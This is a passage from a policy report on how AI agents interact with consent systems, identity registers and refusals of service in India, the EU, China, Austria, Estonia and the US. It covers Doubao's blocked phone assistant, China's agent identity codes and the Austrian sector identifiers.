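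| Body in the middle | Aggregator: who asked which bank for what, and when | Wallet provider: only what it needs to run the wallet |

The wallet releases far less, which also limits the damage if the agent provider reads everything the lender does. But this advantage depends on someone issuing the income fact. Otherwise, Alice's lender will probably ask to read her bank account and end up with much the same list as Meera's. EU payment law already allows licensed firms to read accounts with the customer's permission.

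The extra data also helps some people. A street seller with no payslip or tax return can use it to show a lender six months of steady takings, while a system that released only official income statements would exclude her. A better design for both countries would have the bank calculate a few figures, such as average monthly income and lowest balance, and send only those.

Meera might give up after two loan applications, but an agent can easily send ten, and then ten lenders hold her transactions. Her agent should first collect offers using rough figures, then request the records only for the lender she picks. An aggregator could enforce this by limiting how many loan consents may be open at once.

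The agent provider is also the least regulated party in the table. The wallet regulation bars an intermediary that works for a relying party from storing the content of a transaction. An agent that works for the customer is under no equivalent ban, though it may have access to more data. General data protection law still applies to its provider, but a country that wants agents to read official records should apply the same storage ban to them.

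### May an agent give consent?

In both cases so far, a person approved the release. The obvious next step is to let the agent do it.

One argument for letting an agent manage consent is that hardly anyone reads consent forms. An agent can read every form and withdraw permissions that are no longer needed. In Europe, it could also compare each request with the service's entry in the public register, because the rules require every register to be machine-readable. A person standing at a counter is unlikely to make that comparison.

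Letting an agent act without asking each time could matter most to people who struggle with forms. Biometric Update reports that Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab described a 70-year-old woman in rural Bihar whose agent plans her travel, manages her diet, and deals with and pays vendors at the Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage. If she has to approve each exchange between her agent and the vendors' agents, the agent may be of little use to her.

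The objection is that consent then means little. India's data protection law requires consent to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and European law is nearly identical. If Meera's agent approves a hundred requests that she never hears about, she is informed of none of them, yet each service has a record that she agreed. Services also limit what they ask for partly because each extra request annoys customers and some of them leave. An agent doesn't get annoyed, so services would probably ask for more. Whoever sets the agent's defaults would in practice decide what millions of people consent to, and an agent provider that earns money from lenders or advertisers is a poor choice to make that decision.

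For routine requests, defenders of standing rules seem right that tapping "agree" unread in June is no better informed than a rule Meera thought about for five minutes in January, and reflects her wishes less well. Their argument fails for sensitive requests, because in January she couldn't have known which clinic or insurer would ask, or why.

Consent could therefore follow the same pattern as approval of an agent's other actions, with standing rules for routine requests and a human decision for the rest:

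| Request | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact, for a registered service | Approves and logs it |
| One record that a task Meera started needs, for a fixed time | Approves and tells her |
| Health, biometric or children's records, or a full list of transactions | Asks her |
| Continuing access, or permission to pass data on | Asks her |
| More than the service registered for | Refuses and tells her |

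If Meera's agent handles forty requests a month and asks her about only the four sensitive ones, she might read all four screens. The agent can have more freedom to refuse requests or withdraw access than to approve, because she can usually release a record later. But a refusal she doesn't know about could cause a benefit claim to fail, so she needs to see refusals too.

Consent to a service also shouldn't extend to that service's agent. In an example from Larson and colleagues, a nurse retrieves a sick child's records with the mother's consent, and an AI agent guides the nurse through the next steps. The mother agreed to let the clinic see the file, but if the clinic's agent sends it to an outside AI company, the request she approved should have named that company.

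The state should set the list of sensitive items, since agent providers have a reason to keep it short. Requests should be checked outside the agent, because a rule about health records, like Meera's weekly grocery limit, is easy to break if only her agent enforces it. An aggregator, wallet or other intermediary could store her rules, check each request against them, and send the sensitive ones to her phone.

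### India's consent managers

India has just created an intermediary, the consent manager, that could do this for every kind of personal data. It is a company that lets people give, review and withdraw consent across many services from one place. A consent manager owes its duties to the individual, unlike the cookie-consent tools on European websites, which work for the website (Rijo, 2026, *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*).

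Registration opened on 13 November 2026, as expected. Applicants must be Indian companies with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees (about 210,000 dollars). According to Prokerala's *Personal data protection* (2026), the Data Protection Board will decide on the applications and publish a list of the companies it registers. But people can't use consent managers in their dealings with companies until May 2027, and the Board had no chairperson or members when registration opened. The government had invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May. Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) quotes an official saying the appointments weren't final as of 14 November. Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, asks whether the Board is ready to deal with companies that are ready themselves. The Board already has the power to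 investigate consent managers that break their registration conditions, but it can't use that power without members.

The rules don't mention AI agents, but several would affect them. A consent manager must not be able to read the data whose release it arranges, but an agent filling in a form has to read at least some of it, so the same company couldn't easily do both jobs. Consent managers must also avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that use the data, which would be hard for a large AI firm that uses a lot of it. They may not subcontract their duties, so they probably couldn't leave the decisions to someone else's agent.

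Meera's agent would ask for a record, her consent manager would apply her rules without seeing the record, and the service would release it or not. This separation is worth keeping because neither the agent's provider nor the consent manager could both approve a release and read the record. The drawback is that another firm would know whom she deals with, and the rules require it to keep its log of her consents for at least seven years.

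Two sets of intermediaries would control access to financial records, because the Reserve Bank's account aggregators already do much the same job. LiveLaw's *One Function, Two Rulebooks* (2026) compares them to two guards with different qualifications at separate entrances to the same vault. If an agent may approve requests through one set but not the other, lenders will send their requests through the one that allows it. The Board and the Reserve Bank would need to agree on a single rule for agents, which would be easiest to do before May 2027.

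## China: who can refuse service to a person or an agent

A service can refuse an agent's request even when the person it acts for has agreed. China has more experience with organised refusal of service than most countries. Its courts can stop a debtor from buying a high-speed train ticket, and its police ministry runs a login that works across many websites. In autumn 2026, China's biggest apps shut out an AI agent on a phone that the government had licensed.

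People outside China often put all of this down to "social credit", which they imagine as one system.

### Four kinds of record and no national score

In the usual story, the Chinese state gives every citizen a score that rises and falls with their behaviour. No such national score exists. When the government issued new guidelines in 2025, Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) pointed out that they still didn't amount to a universal scoring system for people and companies. "Social credit" covers several sets of records:

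| Record | Who keeps it | What a bad entry can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Financial credit | The central bank's credit reference centre | A loan, or a good interest rate |
| Defiance of court judgments | The courts | Flights, high-speed trains, luxury spending |
| Company conduct | Regulators, who share it in public databases | Government funds, tax breaks, share and bond issues |
| City points | Some local governments | Mostly small local rewards |

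The financial records work much like those of credit bureaus in other countries. Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, has offered its own score, Sesame Credit, since 2015. It runs from 350 to 950, and many foreign reports mistook it for a government score.

Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, comes closest to the popular image of social credit. It gave each resident 1,000 points, added points for volunteering and deducted them for offences such as traffic violations. Other cities ran different schemes, and points from one city didn't count in another. The central government later told cities that they could reward people with high scores but couldn't use low scores to deny basic public services.

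The state pays much more attention to companies. Firms classed as seriously dishonest can lose access to government funds, tax incentives and the securities market, according to Interesse's *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*. A company can apply to have a negative entry removed under rules in force since 1 April 2026, which the law firm CMS describes in *Corporate Reputation in China*. That month, Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reported a plan to unify the rules for evaluating companies, partly to help small firms borrow. An agent that applies for loans or bids for contracts on a company's behalf would encounter these records first.

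In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out a plan for the social credit system that ran to 2020 and covered government, business, society and the courts. Backer (2025) calls the guidelines of 31 March 2025 the first significant general statement from the central leadership since then. The State Council says their 23 measures are meant to bring all types of entities under unified rules. Such rules would make it easier for one body to act on another's records, though they don't require a single score.

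A draft social credit law has been public since 2022, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, which tracks the bill, still listed it as not enacted in January 2026. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) named bills on childcare, road safety and cross-border corruption, but none on social credit. Courts and regulators therefore still work under their own separate rules.

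### From an unpaid debt to a refused ticket

The courts' list probably affects daily life the most. *China's Social Credit System in 2025*, by the consultancy ChoZan, describes it as a list of people and companies that ignore valid rulings and face limits on travel and spending until they settle. The Supreme People's Court set out the detailed procedure in rules issued in 2015 and 2017.

Suppose a court orders Lin, who owns a furniture workshop, to pay a supplier 80,000 yuan.

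1. Lin doesn't pay, so the supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment. The court orders Lin to pay and to declare what he owns, and warns him about the list.
2. The court finds that he can pay but won't. It issues a decision to list him, and an order that restricts his spending.
3. The court enters his name, ID number and case in a national database that the public can search. Other bodies, including government departments, banks and the railway, receive the entry.
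4. Lin tries to buy a seat on a high-speed train. The railway sells tickets against the passenger's ID number, finds his number among the restricted ones and refuses the sale. He can still take a slow train.
5. Lin pays the supplier. The court must delete the entry within three working days, and the railway can sell to him again once it updates its own data.

The list and the spending order are separate, though people often confuse them. A court must restrict the spending of anyone on the list, but it may also restrict a debtor who isn't on it. Someone who has no money to pay shouldn't be on the list, but a spending order may still prevent them from flying.

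According to official figures, the system had blocked nearly 27 million purchases of plane tickets and nearly 6 million of high-speed train tickets by the end of June 2019. These figures are old, and they count refusals, so one debtor could appear many times.

The railway only applies a court's decision and doesn't assess Lin's debt itself. This makes the system cheap to run, but it also means the railway can't tell Lin whether the refusal is right.

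### What an agent booking for Lin would meet

There doesn't seem to be a documented case of the list affecting an agent, so this part is inferred from how the list works.

If an agent tries to book the same seat for Lin, the railway will refuse that booking too, because it checks the passenger, whether the agent uses Lin's login or its own identity. But an agent that gets only an error message may keep trying, or try ten other ticket sites, and the railway may then lock Lin's account because the traffic looks like it comes from a ticket tout's software.

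An agent that learns the reason for a refusal could offer the customer the slow train, find the case number, and draft a request to the court, which can allow necessary spending. A refusal should therefore give a machine-readable reason and name the body that made the decision. The drawback is that the agent provider would learn about the customer's legal troubles, although in this case the list is already public.

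If Lin's agent books a holiday for his mother, the railway sells the ticket because she isn't on the list. But the court order limits Lin's spending, so paying for the holiday could breach it, which can bring a fine or detention. The railway checks only the passenger and can't tell whose money it is receiving. An agent with access to Lin's payment account but no information about the order could breach it several times in an afternoon, and the court would most likely hold Lin responsible.

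In a third case, a neighbour with a clean record uses an agent from a company with a bad one. Today's rules don't seem to require a service to refuse her. But a government policy from May 2026 encourages industry bodies to set up voluntary credit ratings for agent companies. If services began to rely on those ratings, she could lose access because of something her agent's maker did. A service may have good reason to reject an unsafe agent, but it should let her do the same task herself.

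### The national network number

To apply a list online, a service has to know who its users are. Chinese law already requires many online services to check their users' real identities, often through a phone number registered to an ID card. As a result, many companies hold identity data that they can lose or misuse.

The state's digital identity system is the National Network Identity Authentication Public Service. According to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, the Ministry of Public Security quietly put a pilot app in Apple's store in June 2023. A draft regulation in July 2024 drew more than 17,000 comments, by the official count. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2025.

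A person applies through the app with her ID document. She gets a network number (a string of letters and digits that doesn't reveal her name) and a network certificate that contains the number. When she opens an account on a video site, she can verify herself with these instead of giving the site her name and ID number. The state's platform checks them and confirms to the site that she is a real, identified person.

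| | Ordinary real-name check | Network number |
|---|---|---|
| What the site gets | Her phone number, or her name and ID number | A confirmation |
| What the state's platform gets | Usually little, unless officials ask the site | Who verified, with which site, and when |

Biometric Update's *China approves Cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme* reports that a site shouldn't ask for further readable identity details from someone who chooses the network number. This protects the person because a site can't leak an ID number it never had. There are exceptions where the law requires more details, as it does for banks.

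The same regulations limit the state's platform to the information that authentication strictly needs, but the platform still has to know whose number it is checking and which site sent the request. The police could already demand user records from one company at a time. The network number could let them see in one place where a person has accounts, and only a rule about what the platform may keep prevents this. The European wallet is meant to avoid this kind of central view.

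Officials call the service voluntary, and people can still verify themselves in other ways. But where the law requires a real-name check, people can choose only who does it. They would lose that choice if sites found it cheaper to accept only the network number.

Supporters mainly cite privacy, and the government reports that the media and internet users back its aims. The rights groups Chinese Human Rights Defenders (CHRD) and ARTICLE 19 warned in *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) that the draft would further restrict free expression and hinder human rights defenders. A critic quoted in CHRD's *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025) fears that the authorities could "effectively erase your entire online existence" by revoking a certificate. He points out that until now, someone banned from one platform could still use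 the others.

The critic is describing what the design would allow. As long as sites accept other kinds of verification, a person who loses her certificate loses only a convenience. If the network number became the only way in, a single office could shut her out of all of them, which now takes hundreds of separate bans. Anyone judging a similar scheme should therefore count each year how many services accept nothing else.

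*A Deep Dive into China's Network ID Proposal*, Gong and Qu's law firm analysis of the draft, describes the service as open to natural persons. An agent can't get a network number, so an agent that verifies with its principal's certificate is impersonating her.

### The phone that could use other companies' apps

On 1 December 2025 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, introduced a phone assistant based on its AI model Doubao. It came on the Nubia M153, a phone made with the manufacturer ZTE. The assistant reads the screen from screenshots and simulates taps and swipes, so it can operate apps whose developers have not added support for it. Someone could say "order me a milk tea", and the assistant would open a delivery app, pick a shop and fill the basket, leaving the person to confirm the payment.

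Apps began blocking the phone within days. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025), in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, reported that WeChat logged people out with a warning about an abnormal login environment. WeChat, which belongs to Tencent, is the app most of China uses for messages and much else. Banking apps also rejected the phone. According to Lawfare, so did the shopping site Taobao and its sister payment app Alipay.

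WeChat denied taking any special action and suggested that the assistant had triggered existing security controls. This is plausible, because a fraud filter can't easily distinguish an agent tapping through a logged-in session from a thief who has taken over the phone. But a company that was blocking a rival would also want people to believe this explanation.

ByteDance backed down on 5 December. China Daily (2025) reported that the company would adjust what the assistant could do in finance, games and apps that pay people for activity. ByteDance also called for protection of users' right to use AI.

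ByteDance's next attempt had a permission system. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) reports that the consumer version came out on 14 September 2026, with the function that operates the phone still in beta. Alongside it, ByteDance published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets a developer allow or refuse the assistant for a whole app, a single page or a particular action. It works rather like the file in which a website lists the pages that search engines should skip.

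For the first 30 days, the assistant would operate another company's app only if the developer had agreed. After that, ByteDance would treat silence as permission and open up apps gradually according to their risk, but it would always respect a developer's explicit refusal. The newspaper 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily) tried the second phone, the NaviX Ultra, when it went on sale on 16 September. The assistant could use ByteDance's own products but couldn't operate WeChat, Taobao, the delivery app Meituan or the social app Xiaohongshu.

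When the 30 days ended in October, 151 apps had refused, according to Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). 钛媒体 (TMTPost), a technology news site, counted 155. By Yicai's count, Tencent owned 65 of the apps and Alibaba 23, together nearly three-fifths of the list. Another 14 belonged to the video company Kuaishou and 11 to Meituan. Two large banks, all three big telecom operators, and the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi also refused. People could still use all these apps by hand on the phone.

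The published list doesn't include reasons. Two explanations fit, and they point to different remedies.

One explanation for the refusals is safety. WeChat contains messages from other people who never agreed to let ByteDance's software read them. A bank that must refund stolen money also has good reason to keep out software it can't identify. Banks don't compete much with ByteDance, so their refusals are the best evidence for this explanation.

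The other is competition. 深蓝财经 (Shenlan Finance), a business news site, argues that a person who asks Doubao to pick the best-value phone may still buy it on Taobao, but Doubao now controls what she sees. Taobao's power comes largely from controlling that itself. The article also reports that in June WeChat began letting developers open their services inside WeChat to AI, and that Meituan was among the first testers, so Meituan evidently doesn't object to agents as such.

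Meituan's case doesn't settle the matter because WeChat's arrangement differs from Doubao's in both the company behind it and the method of access. WeChat uses a channel that the developer has built and can limit, while Doubao operates the screen. A better test would be whether Meituan would give ByteDance access through a similar channel on similar terms.

Under these arrangements an agent needs approval from both the user and the app. *你的AI助手或许要被App挡在门外了双重授权是针对智能体的花园围墙* (2026), in Yicai's Chinese-language newspaper 第一财经日报, calls this double authorisation a walled garden against agents. Requiring the app's approval is easier to justify for a private chat app than for an essential service. For a public service, a valid mandate and a proper login should be enough.

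### What the 2026 rules require of agents

China's Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator), industry ministry and state planning commission issued the country's first policy framework for agents on 8 May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* gives a full English translation.

The framework calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's permission, and decisions an agent may make by itself. Users must keep the right to know about an agent's own decisions and to have the final say, and an agent mustn't exceed what the user authorised. This is close to what a good mandate would contain. However, the framework doesn't sort actual decisions into these groups, so it's still unclear whether paying a bill or filing a government form needs fresh permission.

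In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use agents and can require filings, tests and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the framework relies mostly on companies to check themselves. It also calls for research into registration platforms that would give agents digital identities.

The identity part moved fastest. On 26 June China published a seven-part standard for connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, relays state television's description of a unified identity system for all AI agents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”* (2026) explains the steps:

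1. A developer applies to an identity registration service provider, which verifies the agent.
2. The registration provider opens an account for the agent, assigns it a code and issues credentials.
3. Two agents check each other's credentials before they work together.
4. The registration provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the agent's registration.

Each code belongs to only one agent, so a registration provider can ban a single bad agent. The shared code proposed in Estonia wouldn't allow this. The Chinese codes also come with credentials, which critics said the Estonian bill lacked.

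Like Vietnam's draft law, the ministry's explanation doesn't describe a mandate. An airline could confirm from the code that Lin's agent is registered, but not that Lin sent it.

The standard is guidance for now. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, written for European companies, reports that the standards body plans to make the identity codes mandatory after pilots. Foreign AI agents operating in China might then need a Chinese code too.

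Industry pledges fill some of the gaps. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) covers a July pledge on personal information. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) covers a November pledge by Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei, Xiaomi and a research institute under the industry ministry. It promises trust systems for agents and better compatibility between companies' products, but it is voluntary. Tencent and Alibaba signed it three weeks after their apps refused Doubao.

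### Did the state or the platforms decide?

In the Doubao dispute, the companies made the decisions that users noticed.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The NaviX Ultra may go on sale | The industry ministry |
| The assistant may not operate WeChat, Taobao or Alipay | Tencent, Alibaba and Ant |
| Silence counts as permission after 30 days | ByteDance |
| Developers should declare whether agents may use their apps | The industry ministry, after the refusals |

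The order of events is good evidence that the state didn't instruct the apps to refuse. *全球首款AI智能体手机获入网许可* (2026), in the state science newspaper 科技日报, reported that the ministry licensed the phone on 1 September, after the companies had completed the whole compliance process. The refusals came afterwards. The May framework had also encouraged agents that can carry out tasks across apps. In December 2025, media reported that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives, but TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025) quotes a source familiar with the matter who called the reports untrue. An anonymous denial is weak evidence, so some private pressure remains possible.

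The state could have overruled the apps, as it did in September 2021, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told internet companies to stop blocking links to one another's services and WeChat began to open up. In 2026 the ministry instead backed the apps' right to refuse agents. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports a notice of 6 November on phones and other devices with built-in agents. In it, the ministry asks for risk assessments and a review by experts before major updates. It also promotes a system, originally ByteDance's idea, in which app developers declare whether they agree to let agents use their apps. From the report, developers don't seem to need a reason to refuse.

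Several of the refusals also came from state-owned companies, including the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and the three telecom operators, so it would be wrong to describe the episode as private firms defying the government. The state-owned companies may well have acted for ordinary commercial or security reasons.

When officials do care about what an agent does, companies act quickly. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling custom humanlike agents in their own apps shortly before state rules on such services took effect on 15 July. Platforms seem free to decide only the questions that the state has left open.

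Mandatory identity codes would change who can refuse service to an agent. Today an agent that WeChat rejects can still work in any app that hasn't blocked it. If every service had to check a registered code, whoever controlled the registration could suspend an agent everywhere at once, even while people were relying on it.

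## Keeping records from different areas of life apart

The Chinese railway can refuse Lin a ticket because it identifies him by the same ID number as the court that listed him. A shared number also lets anyone with access to both sets of records combine them. Linkage means joining records about one person that different bodies collected for different purposes. Some countries use technical barriers to keep health and tax records apart and prevent linkage, but an AI agent that handles a person's medical appointments and taxes can link the two.

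### What a shared number makes cheap

Suppose a country has 20 registers. The number of pairs that somebody could join is

20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190.

If all 20 registers use the same number for each person, an analyst with access can join any two with a line or two of code. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of registers. With 40 registers there are 780 possible pairs, and with the 300 or so databases that Estonia wants its data tracker to cover, there are 44,850.

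If the registers use unrelated numbers, the analyst can still match people by name and date of birth. A country of nine million has only about 300 people for each date of birth, so a full name is usually enough to identify one of them. This is slower and less accurate than matching by a shared number, because people change their names and clerks misspell them.

Governments have good reasons to link some records. Since 2015 Austria has paid family allowance for newborns without waiting for an application. The registry office reports the birth, and the tax office checks that the family qualifies and then pays the allowance, so it also reaches parents who would never have found the form. Austria's 2011 census needed no questionnaires because the statistics office combined existing registers. In Estonia, according to the Riigikogu, the justice ministry is working with other ministries on an AI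 project called Mudila, which aims to find children who would otherwise go without help because each office thinks another one is responsible.

Linking records also exposes fraud and hidden debts. ERR News' *Estonian lawmakers approve new nationwide loan register* describes a law that makes every supervised lender report its loans to one register and check it before making a new loan.

None of these uses requires joining all 190 pairs. Family allowance mostly needs one office to send one fact to another, and one kind of user looks up one thing in the loan register. It is hard to allow these joins without making the others just as easy.

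### Austria's separate numbers

Austria gives each person a different number in each area of government, such as health or tax. It works in four steps:

1. The central residents' register has a 12-digit number for Alice. A body called the SourcePIN Register Authority encrypts it with a secret key, which produces her source number.
2. The system adds a short code for the area, such as GH for health or SA for tax.
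3. It puts the result through a hash function, the same kind of one-way calculation that the European wallet uses.
4. The health register files Alice under the health result, and the tax office files her under the tax result.

With *H* for the hash function, her two identifiers are

health identifier = *H*(source number, GH)

tax identifier = *H*(source number, SA)

The two look unrelated, and nobody can feasibly work out the source number from either. The law requires the authority to publish the method but not the keys, according to 2019 lecture slides from TU Graz, a technical university.

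The encryption in step 1 is needed because, if Austria hashed the 12-digit number directly, a snooper could hash all trillion possibilities on a graphics card within minutes and see which one matched. Estonia would also need a secret starting number to adopt the scheme, rather than hashing its personal codes directly, because there are only about 73 million possible codes for people born in the past century.

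Offices still have to ask each other for information about people. Digital Austria's *Sector-specific personal identifier (ssPIN)*, the government's own explanation, states that an office may hold another area's identifier only in encrypted form. The tax office can therefore send the health register an encrypted identifier, which the register decrypts without the tax office ever learning it. The login page at oesterreich.gv.at, the national services portal, shows users one identifier in readable form and encrypted ones for about ten other areas.

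For companies, the rule in JUSLINE's *§ 14 E-GovG Erzeugung von bPK für die Verwendung des E-ID* replaces the area code with the company's own number, so two shops can't match their customers by identifier.

If Austria's 20 registers were divided into five areas of four, 30 of the 190 possible pairs of registers would be in the same area and remain easy to join. Three kinds of people could still join the other 160.

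The SourcePIN Register Authority can compute anyone's identifier in any area. Digital Austria says the authority may do so itself only in exceptional circumstances, but this is a legal limit rather than a technical one. Anyone who obtained Alice's source number could also compute her identifier in any area, which is why offices may not store the number. Anyone with two copied databases can instead match the records by name. The login page that keeps the identifiers apart also sends the portal Alice's first name, last name and date of birth.

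*bpK#*, a research proposal, would reduce reliance on the central authority by letting users and services compute some identifiers themselves, which should also keep services running when the authority's system is down. The authority also manages powers of representation, according to Digital Austria's *Registers/Core register*. If Austria recorded agents' mandates with it, the one body that can link Alice's records across all areas would also have a list of which agents act for her in each.

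### India's tokens and the 2018 judgment

India's system separates records by organisation instead of by area of life. When a service checks someone's Aadhaar number, UIDAI, which runs the system, can return a 72-character token. According to a UIDAI circular, an organisation gets the same token each time it asks about the same person, but different organisations get different tokens. Organisations that hold only tokens can't use them to match their records with each other's. UIDAI could still match the records because it issues the tokens.

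The scheme has a large exception for "global" agencies, which get the full identity data, according to the Indian news site Firstpost. "Local" agencies get tokens and limited details. If 12 of the 20 bodies were global, any two of them, or 66 possible pairs, could link their records as easily as before.

The tokens also arrived after public and private databases already contained Aadhaar numbers, which led Venkatanarayanan (2018), a critic of Aadhaar, to call the change meaningless. That is an overstatement, since a new database can still start with tokens, but a country that wants separate identifiers should introduce them before its registers fill up with a shared one. He also argued that the global class let UIDAI avoid the question of government surveillance.

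Indian courts were considering the same problem. K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, and other petitioners argued that using one number for welfare, banking and phones would let the state build a profile of everyone. On 26 September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one, but limited it:

- Private companies could no longer demand Aadhaar authentication on the strength of a contract.
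- The state could not force people to link the number to their bank accounts or mobile phones.
- UIDAI could keep records of authentications for six months, not five years.

The state could keep requiring Aadhaar for subsidies and income tax. The majority was reassured that UIDAI doesn't learn why a service is checking someone's identity, and that records are kept separate. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, who dissented, would have struck down the whole scheme.

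The strict limit on private use didn't last long. In 2019 Parliament let banks and telecom companies use Aadhaar with customers who volunteer it, and rules from January 2025 let other private firms apply for permission to authenticate people, for purposes as broad as "ease of living". The majority's reasoning is also weaker where agents are involved. UIDAI may not know why Meera proved her identity to a clinic and a lender on the same day, but the agent that handled both requests has that information.

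### Estonia's 11 registers

In 2025 the Riigikogu passed a law that would have let the Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering, pool data from 11 national registers, according to Ground News (2025). The unit could have analysed profiles and mined the pooled data. The data would have been anonymised, but this could have been reversed when necessary. The Data Protection Inspectorate would have supervised the unit, which would have reported to a parliamentary committee once a year.

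Lawyers and businesses objected before the law took effect. The Estonian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Amendments to the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act Are in Conflict* describes a joint appeal to the president by the Chamber and the Bar Association. They complained that the government had rushed the bill to get EU recovery money, had not properly assessed its effect on privacy, and had ignored the EU's AI Act.

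President Alar Karis refused to sign the law in early July. He accepted that the state may hide some data processing from people when it is looking for crimes, but objected to letting the authority that processes the data decide alone when to hide it. When the unchanged law came back to parliament, nobody voted for it, 70 voted against and 17 abstained, according to ERR News' *Money laundering 'superdatabase' amendment fails to gain a single Riigikogu vote*. The vote reopened the bill for amendments, so it didn't settle whether a narrower pool would be acceptable.

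The same unit was already in trouble over bank data. It had checked about 2,000 full bank statements through an existing data exchange channel, when the law allowed it only basic account information (finding reported in Via Baltica's *Estonia*). Ülle Madise, then Chancellor of Justice, the official who checks laws against the constitution, compared obtaining a full statement to surveillance because the transactions reveal so much about someone's habits, beliefs, movements and friends (ERR News, *Justice chancellor*). The justice minister suspended the unit's access in summer 2025.

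Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026) describes a drawback of the suspension. The unit's head, Matis Mäeker, imagines fraudsters moving 700,000 euros from a Finnish organisation to an Estonian account. The unit would have to tell Finland that it couldn't say where the money went. Fraudsters can empty an account in minutes, so this is probably the best argument for giving investigators fast access to bank records.

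In October 2026 parliament passed a compromise. The unit may request a statement only as far as a specific case requires, and only if it can't get the information another way. It must log each request and its legal basis, and the Data Protection Inspectorate will review requests regularly, according to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026). Under the version at first reading, as the Riigikogu summarised it, people would also be told about a request, but only after five years. At the end of October the amendments still needed the signature of the president, who was now Madise.

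Two reviews of the unit are still under way. The National Audit Office is examining whether the unit's queries can be checked afterwards and expects to report in the third quarter of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *National Audit Office begins audit of FIU data requests* (2026). Estonia's Supreme Court has asked the EU's top court how far the unit may process and keep personal data, according to eucrim's *Case C-222/25*.

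The loan register and the pooled database both put records in one place, but only the loan register was approved. It has fixed contents, fixed users and one purpose, whereas the pooled database would have let the unit pursue whatever its analysis turned up.

### The US agencies

In March 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to remove "information silos", arguing that separate databases hide waste and fraud. Staff from DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, were already inside several agencies' systems. *DOGE's Federal Data Dragnet* (2026), from the small fact-checking site Crosscheck, counts at least 12 such agencies over 18 months and reports that several official watchdogs confirmed mishandling of data.

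Unions sued over the Department of Government Efficiency's (DOGE) access to records at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which has sensitive files on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. On 20 October 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had broken two Privacy Act rules, on disclosing personal records between agencies and on keeping them secure (Trujillo, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, 2026). That summary comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that backed the case. The government had said DOGE needed the access to modernise OPM. The judge found no credible explanation of why that required personal information, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026).

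The ruling came 21 months after the access began. By then OPM had withdrawn the access and many DOGE staff had left government, but the plaintiffs still want any copies of the data deleted, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). The government argues that nothing more is needed (The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026)). The judge has not yet decided on a remedy.

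In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff use Social Security records while a separate case continued, but that ruling on one agency doesn't settle the wider policy. In April 2025 the tax service agreed to help immigration officers find people's addresses, and immigrant groups sued. A proposed class action over employees' data is also going ahead in Washington, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*.

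Austrian-style identifiers would have helped only a little here. They stop two offices from matching their files by number, but a team with a login to both offices can match them by name. The identifiers might have forced the team to ask a separate authority each time it wanted to link records, and that authority could have refused.

### An agent doesn't need a shared number

Suppose Alice lives in Austria, and one agent books her specialist appointments, prepares her tax return and watches her bank account. The health and tax registers still use unrelated codes for her, but the agent doesn't need the codes to link her records, because it already acts for her in all three places. To claim a tax deduction for a treatment, it has to read the clinic's invoice, the bank payment and the tax form together.

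This is useful to her, but it also combines her records in a way that Austria's scheme makes difficult. If the agent runs on its provider's servers and the provider keeps the agent's notes, the provider has the combined file. A provider with a million customers would have a million such files, without the mistakes that come from matching records by name.

| Who wants to join Alice's health and tax records | One shared number | Austrian identifiers | Austrian identifiers and one agent for everything |
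|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst with both databases | Easily | By name and date of birth | By name and date of birth |
| The identifier authority | Not needed | Yes, in exceptional cases | Yes, in exceptional cases |
| Alice's agent provider | No | No | Easily |

The rules on linking records mostly bind the state. An office that is not allowed to join its own registers could ask a court to order the provider to hand over Alice's history, and get her profile in one request. A foreign provider could also receive such orders from its own government. The provider could also use the history itself, for example to decide which loans to show her.

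Restricting an agent to one area helps less if that area is banking, because a full bank statement already amounts to a profile, as Madise said of the investigators. An agent that only has to warn Alice before her balance runs low should get the balance and the upcoming bills, but not the payees' names.

### What the logs reveal

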